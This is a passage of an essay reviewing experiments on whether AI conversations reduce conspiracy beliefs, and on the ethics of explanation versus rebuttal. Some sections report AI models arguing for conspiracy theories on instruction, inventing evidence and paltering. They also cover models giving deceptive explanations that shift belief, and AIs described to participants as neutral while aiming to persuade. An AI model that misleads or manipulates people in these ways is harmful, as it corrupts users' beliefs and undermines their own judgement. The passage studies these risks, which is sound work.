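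The effect sizes were 0.79 in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, compared with an average of 0.16 in Stasielowicz's meta-analysis. Part of that gap arises because such experiments keep only people who rate their theory at 50 or above, which narrows the spread of ratings and so raises the effect size. In a more recent experiment from the same team, the AI lowered belief by about 13 points more than an unrelated conversation did. Dividing by the group's actual spread of 15 points gives an effect size of 0.88. Dividing by the spread of 30 in the invented experiment on cloud tampering gives 0.44, which would still be well above the average.

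### Errors in the published data

In June 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article, a notice that warns readers about a problem while the journal looks into it. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the analysis code screened out participants by different rules from those in the article, and that a mistake in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers have sent the journal corrected code and results.

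The public archive *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) has included corrected files since 29 September 2026. Correct screening leaves 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The original count was 2,190, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Talking to AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs*, so the main analysis has lost 146 people, or about 7%. The archive still gives the average fall in belief as roughly 20%.

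As of early December 2026, *Science* does not appear to have published a correction. The researchers have deposited corrected figures and replacement supplementary materials in a second archive, so they seem to expect one.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that the main effect came from the errors. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also found the effect in new data. The two-month result has less support, because their new experiments measured belief only right after the conversation.

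### Removing one ingredient at a time

*Just the facts*, a preprint from November 2026, reports those new experiments on 2,193 US adults. They signed up for an online survey without knowing that it concerned conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, 1,290 people each named a theory and rated it, and the average rating was 82. Each person then went through one of eight versions of the procedure. One version closely followed the 2024 original, and each of the others changed a single feature.

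| Version | People | Average fall in belief (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dialogue | 333 | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 137 | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| People told that the AI would try to persuade them | 132 | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| People told that they would debate the AI | 131 | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
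| Rated claim leaves out the person's own evidence | 164 | 13.3 | 9.7 to 16.9 |
| People rate the claim before giving their evidence | 137 | 10.3 | 6.8 to 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

Only the AI that could not use evidence or reasoning did clearly worse than the original. Among people who started out leaning towards their theory, 16.5% ended up leaning against it after the original dialogue, compared with 5.7% after the version without evidence or reasoning.

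The similar results for the other six versions are limited evidence that they work equally well, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the effect. Short replies probably weakened the effect little, if at all, since the plausible range runs from 1.5 points less effective than the original to 6.9 points more effective. Telling people about the AI's aim could have reduced the effect by anywhere from 0 to 6 points, although the researchers' analysis found that a loss of more than half the effect was unlikely.

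Even so, given these results, an assistant that wants to leave people free to judge has no good reason to hide that it disagrees. It can also set out to inform people instead of persuading them, without any detectable loss. In the informing version, the researchers told the AI to describe the key evidence, say why each claim was true or false, and address the person's own claims in detail. The AI's instructions matter a great deal. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that an AI told to argue for a conspiracy theory can raise belief in it.

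The version with short replies gives some evidence about how much text people will take in. The AI wrote about 590 words per conversation instead of about 1,230, or roughly 200 words per message instead of 400, and made 18 factual claims per conversation instead of 26. The mechanistic reply to the farmer is about 210 words, no longer than messages that worked well in this experiment. But the participants were paid and had a survey to finish, so a farmer reading on a phone may give up sooner.

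Two versions in the table tested whether the way belief was measured affected the results. Participants normally rated their belief in a statement that could include their own evidence, so a lower rating might have meant only that they had given up one bad argument. Leaving that evidence out made no detectable difference, and neither did asking for the rating earlier. The second experiment, with 903 people, added a control group that talked with the AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. Belief in that group fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 after the original dialogue, so little of the effect comes from high ratings drifting back towards the middle.

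People also seem unlikely to have lowered their ratings to please the researchers. Their ratings hardly changed when the AI argued without evidence, even though it told them just as plainly that their theory was false.

### How close this comes to a flat rebuttal

The AI without evidence comes closest in these experiments to a flat rebuttal. The researchers told it to make clear that it believed the theory was false, but not to use rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations or any other reason-based strategy.

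With reasons ruled out, the AI didn't just deny the theory but used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked the person to think about the people the event had affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks and the emergency workers who responded. Someone who has just offered evidence of a cover-up may find that irritating. In one of the statistical analyses in *Just the facts*, appeals to harm and empathy went with slightly smaller falls in belief. A plain "no" might therefore have worked a little better than this version, or it might have worked less well, since the AI had three messages in which to express its disagreement.

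Belief fell by 1.4 points in the control group. If it would have fallen that much anyway, arguing without evidence lowered belief by about 2.4 points and the original dialogue lowered it by about 9.5. This comparison is rough because the first experiment had no control group of its own.

A second project, reported in *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026) by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, used almost the same instructions in two experiments with Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 US presidential election. Each person wrote their own claim about the election and rated how sure they were of it.

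One experiment, with 598 people, included a control group that had a conversation about cats and dogs. An AI that called a claim false without giving reasons left people as sure of the claim as the control group was. An AI that gave reasons against the claim lowered people's certainty by 4.4 points compared with the control group. The other experiment had 1,170 people and no control group. In that experiment, the AI that gave reasons lowered certainty by 4.1 points more than the AI that did not.

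The results are less clear for how likely people thought it was that fraud had changed the outcome. In the larger experiment, the AI that gave reasons lowered this broader belief by 3.7 points more than the bare denial did. In the smaller one, the AI that gave reasons lowered it by 3.6 points and the bare denial by 2.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So evidence reliably weakened the specific claim a person made, but had a less consistent effect on the broader belief that the claim supported.

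The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions, because Hopkins and colleagues used GPT-4o for the denials and GPT-4 Turbo for the replies with reasons. In the chat version of the larger experiment, 15% of people dropped out of the conversations with reasons, compared with 7% of those who received only denials. The results were similar when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

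Both projects suggest that a denial without reasons does little to persuade people who already hold a theory and have thought of arguments for it. Neither provides much evidence about people who have only half-heard a rumour, and they may well accept a short "no" from an assistant they trust.

### Evidence and explanation arrive together

The abstract of *Just the facts* concludes that the conversations work mainly by supplying counterevidence. That may be true, but the experiments cannot separate the effect of counterevidence from the effect of offering another explanation. The instruction that made the AI less effective ruled out both, and every version that worked allowed both. The result is strong evidence that reasons matter, but it does not show whether a mechanistic explanation works better than a list of contrary facts. The researchers acknowledge part of this problem, noting that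 the instruction removed specific facts, citations and precise claims together.

They also used GPT-4o to rate the AI's first message in each conversation on 16 persuasion strategies, then used principal component analysis to group strategies whose ratings tended to rise and fall together. "Alternative explanations" fell into the same group as pointing out fallacies and presenting conflicting evidence. These three strategies matched the group at 0.86, 0.83 and 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match.

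A first message rated one standard deviation higher on this group of strategies was associated with a further 4.9-point fall in belief, compared with 3.2 points for citing sources and experts. Building rapport and telling stories made almost no difference. But because the AI tended to offer alternative explanations and conflicting evidence together, ratings of the whole group cannot show how much each contributed.

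These figures are also correlations. Some theories are easier to refute, and the AI presumably has more facts to offer against them. People might have given up those theories more readily whatever form the reply took.

The researchers used AI models to extract about 58,000 claims from the conversations and sort them into six categories, including specific empirical claims, logical inferences and moral judgements. But none of the categories is for explanations of how something works.

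As a result, parts of an explanation can count as plain facts. One example of a specific empirical claim in *Just the facts* is that a rod along the top edge of the Apollo flag held it out, which explains why the flag can look as if it is waving where there is no wind. Another is that steel in the World Trade Center may have reached 1,000°C, which helps to explain how a beam can sag without melting. Someone who doubted the Moon landing because of the flag would learn the mechanism from the claim about the rod alone.

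Conversations in the first experiment contained about 13 specific empirical claims on average, but fewer than one when the AI had to avoid using evidence. The AI's success was associated with specific content, but these results don't show how many of the 13 claims contradicted the person's theory and how many explained what had happened.

Comparing theories gives little indirect evidence about whether mechanisms matter. If they matter most when people misunderstand a physical system, conversations about collapsing towers should depend on explanation more than conversations about who ordered a killing. Among people who discussed their theories, belief fell by different amounts depending on the topic. But the second experiment found no significant difference between topics after comparing each with the control group, and it had only a few people for each topic.

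People who said they had already heard many arguments against their theory, or had discussed it with people who disagreed, changed their minds about as much as everyone else. The AI must have supplied something those earlier arguments lacked, which could have been a mechanism, better evidence, or an answer to their own reasons instead of somebody else's.

*Just the facts* also cites experiments on political persuasion with similar results. Lin and colleagues had AI systems canvass for candidates in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and the systems were much less persuasive when they weren't allowed to make factual claims. These results support using evidence, but they are little help in judging the value of causal explanations, because a reason to vote for someone usually doesn't describe how a system produces an outcome.

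Belief ratings also cannot measure whether an explanation left people better informed, and *Just the facts* reports no test of what they understood after the conversation.

### When little evidence exists

An AI discussing an old conspiracy theory can draw on decades of investigation. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested AI conversations about events so recent that hardly anything was known. They surveyed 472 people 3 to 11 days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 people 6 to 8 days after an assassin killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All of them suspected a conspiracy. Some discussed their suspicion with an AI, some read a list of the known facts, and some talked with the AI about something else.

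The conversation about people's suspicions lowered belief in their own theory by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, compared with the unrelated conversation. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did, so the list alone lowered belief by only about one point.

In the Trump experiment, the AI had no good account of the gunman's motives. Compared with conversations about older theories, it relied less on facts and reasoning and more on urging caution when little is known, asking open-ended questions and advising people to use credible sources. People's belief in a plot fell, although their trust in the official explanation did not rise significantly, perhaps because no clear one yet existed.

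This counts against a strong version of the gap account, since people can evidently become less sure of a plot while not knowing why the event happened. It doesn't contradict the warehouse experiments, though. The assassination experiments relied on ratings and people's own descriptions of their theories, which may miss the lingering influence seen in the students' reasoning.

This means that admitting ignorance need not be a failure for an assistant. However, the fall of about 7 points was only around half the 13 points that the same team later found with established theories. Having more to say probably helps, but the two studies also differed in their theories, models and participants.

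The researchers also tested whether the conversations affected belief in later rumours. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found another gunman near him. People who had earlier debated their suspicions with the AI had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second incident would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about an attack on a church in Michigan and found no effect, although general belief in conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower. The results are mixed and the Trump experiment was not preregistered, so this is only weak evidence that such conversations protect people against later rumours.

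### One good message

The second experiment in *Just the facts* suggests that people don't need a conversation to change their beliefs, even though the static list did poorly. Some people read a single message from GPT-5.2 that responded to their own reasons, with no chance to reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for those who had the full three-round conversation. After adjusting for the control group and for people's starting beliefs, the message kept an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%.

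The difference between the message and the conversation was not statistically significant, but the estimate suggests some benefit from talking. About 5% of people in the full conversation left without giving a final rating, compared with under 1% of those who read the message, although a technical failure had prevented five of the 18 who left the conversation from receiving any message from the AI. Outside an experiment, where nobody pays people to stay, a good first answer is likely to matter more than planning three rounds of conversation.

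A single tailored message worked well and a general list of facts hardly worked at all, which suggests that the effect depends on answering the person's own reasons. But the two results come from different experiments, and the list also covered events only days old and gave information without arguing against any theory. Neither project ran a fair test of tailoring, in which the AI would send the same argued reply to everyone who holds a given theory. *Just the facts* varied length, aim and framing, but the AI had the person's reasons in every version.

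Tailoring arguments to someone's values seems to add nothing to tailoring them to the person's reasons. Hopkins and colleagues had an AI fit its arguments to each person's values without revealing that it knew them, and this did no better than answering the person's claims. An assistant can do without this technique, especially since it relies on concealment. In the same experiment, they also found no significant difference between a chat window and an ordinary survey page.

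Preparing people for rumours also seems to work in either format. Before the 2024 US election, researchers gave registered voters AI-written material about false election rumours, as an article or through a chatbot. Both reduced confidence in the rumours, at the time and when researchers asked again later that November.

### Who is speaking and who is listening

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested whether people accept the AI's arguments because they think machines are more objective than people. In this preregistered experiment with 955 people, belief fell about as much among those who thought they were talking to a human expert as among the rest. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that the result also held for other questionable ideas, and that it points to the quality of the arguments as the explanation.

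Trust in AI still plays some part. When *Just the facts* combined three experiments with 2,594 people, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with an effect about 2 points larger. But people with fairly low trust still lowered their ratings by nearly 11 points more than the control group. A rebuttal without reasons should depend more on trust, though none of these studies varied both who was speaking and whether they gave reasons in the same experiment.

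In an experiment with 1,224 US adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, some people discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model instructed to debunk it. Their belief fell substantially compared with two control groups, and those who had started out with unfavourable views of Jews came to see them more favourably. These results run against the pessimistic view, which predicts that beliefs bound up with a person's identity or with hostility to a group should resist argument.

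In *Just the facts*, even people whose friends and family mostly shared their theory lowered their rating of it by about 7 points more than the control group. The conversation lowered belief by 9.8 points for theories that people called very or extremely important to their view of the world, and by 14.7 points for less important ones. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is in the direction the pessimists would expect. People who were more willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence also changed their minds more, although the researchers measured this willingness only after the conversation.

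Most people did not give up their theories. In the second experiment, 23% of those who had leaned towards their theory ended up leaning against it after the full conversation, and the other 77% finished at 50 or above. In the first experiment, the researchers asked people whose rating had not fallen why the AI had failed to persuade them. Some said its replies lacked depth or evidence, and others thought it was biased.

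## When an explanation misleads or manipulates

An AI that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory might also be able to talk them into one. Costello and colleagues tested this in their 2026 experiments on truth constraints, with 3,996 American adults. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept only people who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100, so that belief could move either way, and randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

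### Arguing for the theory

In the first, second and fourth experiments, the AI had permission to invent evidence. The third used a truth constraint, an instruction to argue using only accurate information. The last column of the table shows what share of the AI's checkable claims supporting the theory was rated false in the fact-check.

| Version of the AI | Rise in belief after it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief after it argued against the theory (points) | False claims when arguing for the theory |
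|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o as released | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with a truth constraint | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

Without a truth constraint, the AI raised belief about as well as it lowered it, and models differed in which they did better, so truth had no consistent advantage on average. Inventing more evidence didn't seem to make a model more persuasive. Claude raised belief more than Gemini with less than half the share of false claims, though the two models differ in many other ways. But in the first experiment, large changes were more common when the AI argued for the truth. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for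 it.

People also seemed to like being told that they were right. In the first experiment, they rated the AI that argued for their theory 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they had not heard before, and the AI that argued against it 5.1. They also thought the AI that agreed with them made stronger arguments, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after talking to it. They considered the two about equally unbiased. The second experiment gave similar ratings, but an analysis of all four together found higher ratings for the AI that argued against the theory. Costello and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so this finding is uncertain.

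The truth constraint cut the rise in belief by almost two-thirds and hardly changed the fall. It reduced the rise in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations, the AI did not argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief in this group fell by 14 points on average. When the AI did argue for the theory, it raised belief about two-thirds as much as the unconstrained GPT-4o had. These comparisons are between separate experiments, and people in the third were about eleven years younger on average than people in the second. The age difference probably matters little, because age did not predict how easily the AI could change someone's belief.

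A truth constraint is only as good as the AI's information. GPT-4o has a great deal of information about the Moon landing, but it may not have enough to tell which of two accounts of last week's flood is accurate.

The table leaves out GPT-5.2, which mostly did not follow the researchers' instructions. When told to argue for the theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations, argued against it in 63% and refused in 16%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people in these conversations. The other three models in that experiment tried to persuade people of the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations. Whether an assistant will promote a false theory on instruction therefore seems to depend on its developer's choices, which users cannot see.

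Safeguards may also work better on falsehoods that fact-checkers have already refuted. Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *CONSPIRED*, asked six AI models to make short texts sound more journalistic. The models complied with 40% of the requests when the text came from an online conspiracy article, but with 20% when it was a claim that fact-checkers had refuted. The test used just 50 texts of each kind, and rewriting a passage differs from arguing for it. Still, a passage that hints at a plot without asserting anything plainly false is harder to recognise as misinformation.

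The false beliefs were easy to reverse, at least immediately. If the AI had argued for a theory, Costello and colleagues told the participant after the final ratings that it might have lied, and a second AI rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. In the second, one person's belief that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the rebuttal.

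This correction had advantages that most corrections lack. The second AI had the full transcript, the researchers admitted the deception, and only minutes had passed. The researchers also measured belief with a rating, which can miss the lingering influence seen in the warehouse experiments.

In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to post it. The share who would probably post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, and rose by no more than 9 points with any model after the AI argued for it. People may be more careful about what they tell others than about what they privately consider likely.

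### How mostly accurate facts can mislead

In each of the first three experiments, most of what the AI told people in support of their theory was accurate. Costello and colleagues also looked separately at the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims. Belief still rose by about 11 points in the first two experiments and 5 in the third. Using true statements to create a false impression is called paltering, and the windmills of Maharashtra show how it can work. This reply is an illustration:

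> Maharashtra's wind power grew quickly around 2000, and Satara and Sangli had a run of droughts in the same years. A comparison of the 1972 and 2012 monsoons in 17 districts found only four that were drier in 2012, and three of those four have large wind farms. The weather department told parliament that windmills do not affect rainfall, but gave no reasons. By 2009, people in Sangli had filed hundreds of complaints about how wind companies acquired land.

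Every sentence in the reply is true, so a fact-checker checking each one separately would find nothing to correct. But the reply leaves out the severe drought of 1972, before there were any turbines, and the flood of 2005, when there were more than a thousand. It compares two years out of more than a century and omits how many of the thirteen wetter districts also have wind farms. The land complaints give people a good reason to distrust the companies, but they would exist whether or not turbines affect rain.

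A fact supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. If wind companies cheat farmers equally often whether or not the theory about the rain is true, the complaints should not change anyone's opinion of it. In practice the complaints probably do, because they make the companies seem willing to do what they are accused of.

Costello and colleagues describe the same techniques in their experiments, where the AI emphasised suggestive facts, left out context and put true claims side by side so that they implied a false conclusion. An assistant therefore has to check each sentence and also what the whole reply will lead the person to believe, even when it is arguing for the truth. An assistant that mentions the 1972 drought but leaves out the rainfall comparison is also choosing facts to suit its conclusion.

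### More claims, less accuracy

An assistant can also mislead people because its developer or operator wanted it to be persuasive, even if no one intended it to say false things. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 AI models argue for political positions with 76,977 people in the UK. They tested eight instructions on how to persuade. The most effective, to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible.

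The same instruction to concentrate on facts made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction and 78% under others. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another. Selecting the replies most likely to persuade also reduced accuracy. Among the open models the researchers prepared themselves, it increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

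The falsehoods do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. However, this was a weak test, because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A plausible explanation for the falsehoods is that a model told to produce many facts runs out of reliable ones and continues with less reliable ones.

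People are poor at noticing when this happens. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with debating champions, professional canvassers and other people in nearly 19,000 conversations. People whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also linked to people's sense of having learned a lot as strongly as accurate claims were.

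In these conversations, which typically lasted about 14 minutes, the AI made around 37 checkable claims, more than anyone could check. Its messages were nearly 300 words long and arrived almost instantly. When limited to the length and speed of a human debater's messages, the AI made about 12 claims, and its effect fell by about 4 points, to the level of the coached debating champions.

That is a real loss of persuasive power, though perhaps an acceptable one if the aim is to give people time to think. The loss might be smaller for conspiracy theories, where telling the AI to keep its replies short made no detectable difference. Much of this research concerns policy opinions, where there may be no correct answer, so the figures do not transfer directly to a factual question such as why the rains were late.

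### Is a fluent mechanism worse than a fluent denial?

A false mechanism may do more harm than a false denial, because someone who believes it can apply it to other events and form more false beliefs. It also feels like understanding, so it may feed the illusion of explanatory depth.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn et al., 2025) reports the closest test of this. In the study, 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then told them whether each headline was true or false, and they could change their rating. Some got only the verdict, while others also got a short explanation. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

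A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.3 (about 18 and 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100), so most of the increase came from the verdict. Deceptive explanations also changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

For people who have believed a conspiracy theory for years, most of the danger of being misled or manipulated may come from an AI's explanations rather than its verdicts. They hardly respond to a denial without reasons, whereas someone with no opinion about a headline will often accept an AI's verdict.

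The study is also a limited guide to mechanisms because its explanations were a sentence or two long and mostly cited facts without describing how anything works. GPT-3 wrote them, according to an earlier version of the research, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). Today's models write much more convincingly.

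Deceptive explanations for false headlines were less effective when they would not have supported the verdict even if true. This flaw made no significant difference for true headlines. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to accept a false one after reading a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they were overconfident.

This suggests that people find it easier to spot a missing step in an argument than a false or irrelevant fact. Danry and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an AI assistant says that making vaccines is the leading cause of the climate crisis and names two manufacturing processes. Vaccine makers do use both processes, but there is no evidence that they produce significant emissions. Someone who looked up the processes would find that they exist, and might be more convinced.

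How the AI talks matters as well as what it says. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment led by researchers from Penn State and the University of Georgia in which 477 people tried what they thought was a new health assistant. It gave all of them wrong information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People rated the assistant as more credible when it was more conversational. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, attribute this to people being less likely to see such an assistant as a mere machine without human judgement.

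The experiment cannot show whether a conversational manner makes people trust errors in particular or everything an assistant tells them, because every answer in it was wrong. The second seems more likely. If so, a conversational manner does harm only when the assistant is wrong, and people usually cannot tell when it is.

The researchers also gave some people a button to verify the assistant's answers. Nearly half of them clicked it, and only those who did trusted the assistant less. Those who clicked may already have had doubts, so a button might do less for people who trust the assistant completely. An icon warning that the information might be wrong had little effect.

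A false mechanism can be easier to detect than a false denial because it can make predictions that fail. The farmer who was told to expect rain on 10 June will know by the 11th that something was wrong with the explanation, though the seed may already be planted. A false "nobody is tampering with the clouds" makes no specific prediction. But if the gap account is right, a false mechanism should be harder to correct later. Nobody seems to have compared false mechanisms and false denials over time.

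### Two definitions of manipulation

Manipulation needs a separate definition from misleading, because an assistant can mislead someone by accident and can manipulate someone into a true belief. The definition also has to separate manipulation from honest persuasion. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) broadly describes manipulation as a means of getting someone to do something they were not initially inclined to do, but a good argument can do that too.

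One common definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. Frightening someone so badly that they stop thinking would count, and so would wearing them down until they agree. Giving the farmer rainfall records would not, because they affect the farmer's belief only if the farmer judges them good evidence.

This definition has trouble with cases in which the victim reasons well. Suppose a nonreligious politician quotes scripture so that religious voters will think the politician shares their values. The voters reason sensibly from what they hear, and the politician relies on that. We could say that the politician subverts their reasoning by giving them false information, but then almost any lie would count as manipulation.

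The rival definition treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a philosophy paper, the most influential account is that manipulators try to make people violate what the manipulators themselves regard as the norms of belief, desire or emotion. The politician is a manipulator on this view because he wants voters to trust him for a reason he knows is bad. The paper argues that this account fails in the cases that matter most.

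Applying the trickery definition to an AI assistant requires deciding whose standards count. An AI may not have standards of its own in the relevant sense, but the people who train and instruct it do. In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, the researchers knew that the AI might use false evidence, so the trickery was in the instruction. If an assistant gives the farmer a wrong explanation because the model is mistaken, the farmer is misled but not manipulated under either definition.

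### Four hard cases

Suppose the farmer asks for a sowing calendar and mentions in passing that the windmills drove the rain away. A one-sentence correction gives the farmer a reason to weigh, so it is not manipulation on either definition, and it may be useful if the mistake would affect when the farmer sows. Three paragraphs would not be manipulation either, but they would be presumptuous, because the farmer only asked for a calendar.

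A hidden aim is harder to defend. In the 2024 conspiracy dialogues, the AI aimed to persuade participants, but the researchers described it to them as neutral. The AI mostly gave reasons, so it engaged people's reasoning. But people judge an argument partly by who is making it, and they may look harder for omissions if they know the speaker wants to persuade them. On the trickery view, the false description is the problem, however good the AI's arguments were. The false description was also unnecessary, since telling people about the AI's aim did not detectably weaken the effect.

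Presenting selected facts is trickery when the speaker knows that the missing facts would change the person's mind. Some philosophers say this holds even when the conclusion is true, because the person had a right to information they would have considered relevant. But every explanation leaves things out, and whether an omission is manipulative depends on the reason for it. The mechanistic reply to the farmer did not mention the rain belt that follows the sun, which is fine if the aim was to save space. However, if the assistant has presented other rainfall records as evidence, it should not drop the 1972 and 2012 comparison just because that comparison helps the other side.

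Finally, suppose the farmer says, "I don't want to talk about the windmills any more," and the assistant keeps returning to them. Each message might contain a good argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists continual nagging among the tactics that could reasonably be called manipulation. Nagging fits the first definition, because it works by exhausting people instead of convincing them, but it fits the second badly, because the person knows what is going on. The same list includes making someone doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on the manipulator's advice. An assistant that told the farmer that monsoons are too complicated for laypeople would be doing something close to that, even if it then gave the right answer.

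Pressure can be justified when someone is in danger. If a person who is about to drink bleach says they don't want to discuss it, the assistant should warn them again.

### One assistant and millions of people

The best argument for explaining is that people can check an explanation, which respects their autonomy. If the assistant says that the monsoon stalled across the whole state, a farmer can look at the weather department's map, ask a cousin in another district or wait for next June. If the explanation is wrong, the farmer has some chance of finding out, which a flat rebuttal doesn't offer.

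People may not check a claim even when they can. Only about half of the people in the health experiment clicked the button, and people in the political conversations could not tell true claims from false ones. The argument still holds in a weaker form, because not everyone needs to check. If a reply makes a specific claim about the rain in Mumbai, one sceptical neighbour or journalist can expose a mistake for everybody. But this works only if replies contain a manageable number of claims and other people can see them, and most conversations with an assistant are private.

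A deeper objection is that it is a problem for one company's assistant to steer millions of people, even when the assistant is right. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots each week. They argue that even if persuasive AI becomes available to everyone, its suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. These suppliers are unelected, and they could change their decisions without the public noticing.

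People who rely on the same source also share its mistakes. Suppose 101 villagers judge a rumour independently and each has a 70% chance of being right. The majority will almost never be wrong, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. If they all instead accept the answer of an assistant that is right 95% of the time, each villager is more likely to be right, but one time in twenty the whole village will be wrong and no villager will point out the mistake.

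There are several replies to this objection. Real villagers mostly hear rumours from one another, so they don't judge them independently, and the comparison makes the village look better than it is. Silence isn't neutral either, because an assistant that won't say whether windmills stop the rain leaves the farmer with whatever the opposition party or the wind company says. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the right comparison is with the persuasion people would otherwise encounter, much of which is selective or misleading. They add that cheap, capable advocacy could help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals.

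The effect of a single conversation also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring, but less so for an assistant that someone consults every day.

These replies are more convincing when the assistant is answering a question than when it is trying to change somebody's mind. The farmer who asks why the rain was late has invited an answer, and any answer will influence what the farmer believes. A company that told its assistant to raise a list of theories with everyone, in order to reduce belief in them, would be trying to change the minds of people who hadn't asked, even if every theory was false. It would also have to choose the theories, and such a list might once have included the true claim that the tobacco industry used fake experts.

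The laboratories' published policies reflect some of these concerns. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to avoid manipulation, rely on legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and protect people's ability to reach their own conclusions. It gives the large number of conversations as one reason for caution. In May 2024, in the first version of the Model Spec, its guidance on model behaviour, OpenAI advised its models to inform people without trying to change their minds. In versions from 2025, it asked them to help people find the truth and not to pursue an agenda of their own.

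The 2024 rule would have prohibited the original conspiracy dialogues, in which the AI tried to persuade people. It would arguably have allowed the version in which the AI tried only to inform them, which lowered belief in conspiracy theories about as much. But a policy does not guarantee how a model will behave. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released after it published the constitution, still argued for conspiracy theories in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to.

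### Working rules

These rules are for an assistant answering someone who believes a false claim. Some rest on experiments, and others on the ethical arguments above.

- Say openly that you disagree, and do not claim to be neutral while arguing for a conclusion.
- Before replying, ask what someone who accepted every sentence would end up believing. If that would be false, or more certain than the evidence allows, rewrite the reply.
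- Mention the best evidence on the other side if it would affect how the person weighs the case, as the comparison of 1972 and 2012 might with the windmills.
- Make a few claims that the person can check, and include at least one that they can check without trusting you or the people they suspect.
- Keep the tone and the confidence separate. A friendly reply can still say "I'm not sure how much El Niño contributed."
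- Correct a claim that nobody asked about only if it matters to what the person is trying to do, and do it briefly. If they don't want to discuss it, stop, unless someone could get hurt.
- Explain the facts and leave the person to decide what to do about them. The farmer can accept that turbines did not delay the rain and still oppose a wind farm because of how the company bought the land.
- If you gave a wrong explanation earlier, say which step was wrong and give the right one. A general apology leaves the rest of the explanation in place.

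## Testing whether explanation beats rebuttal

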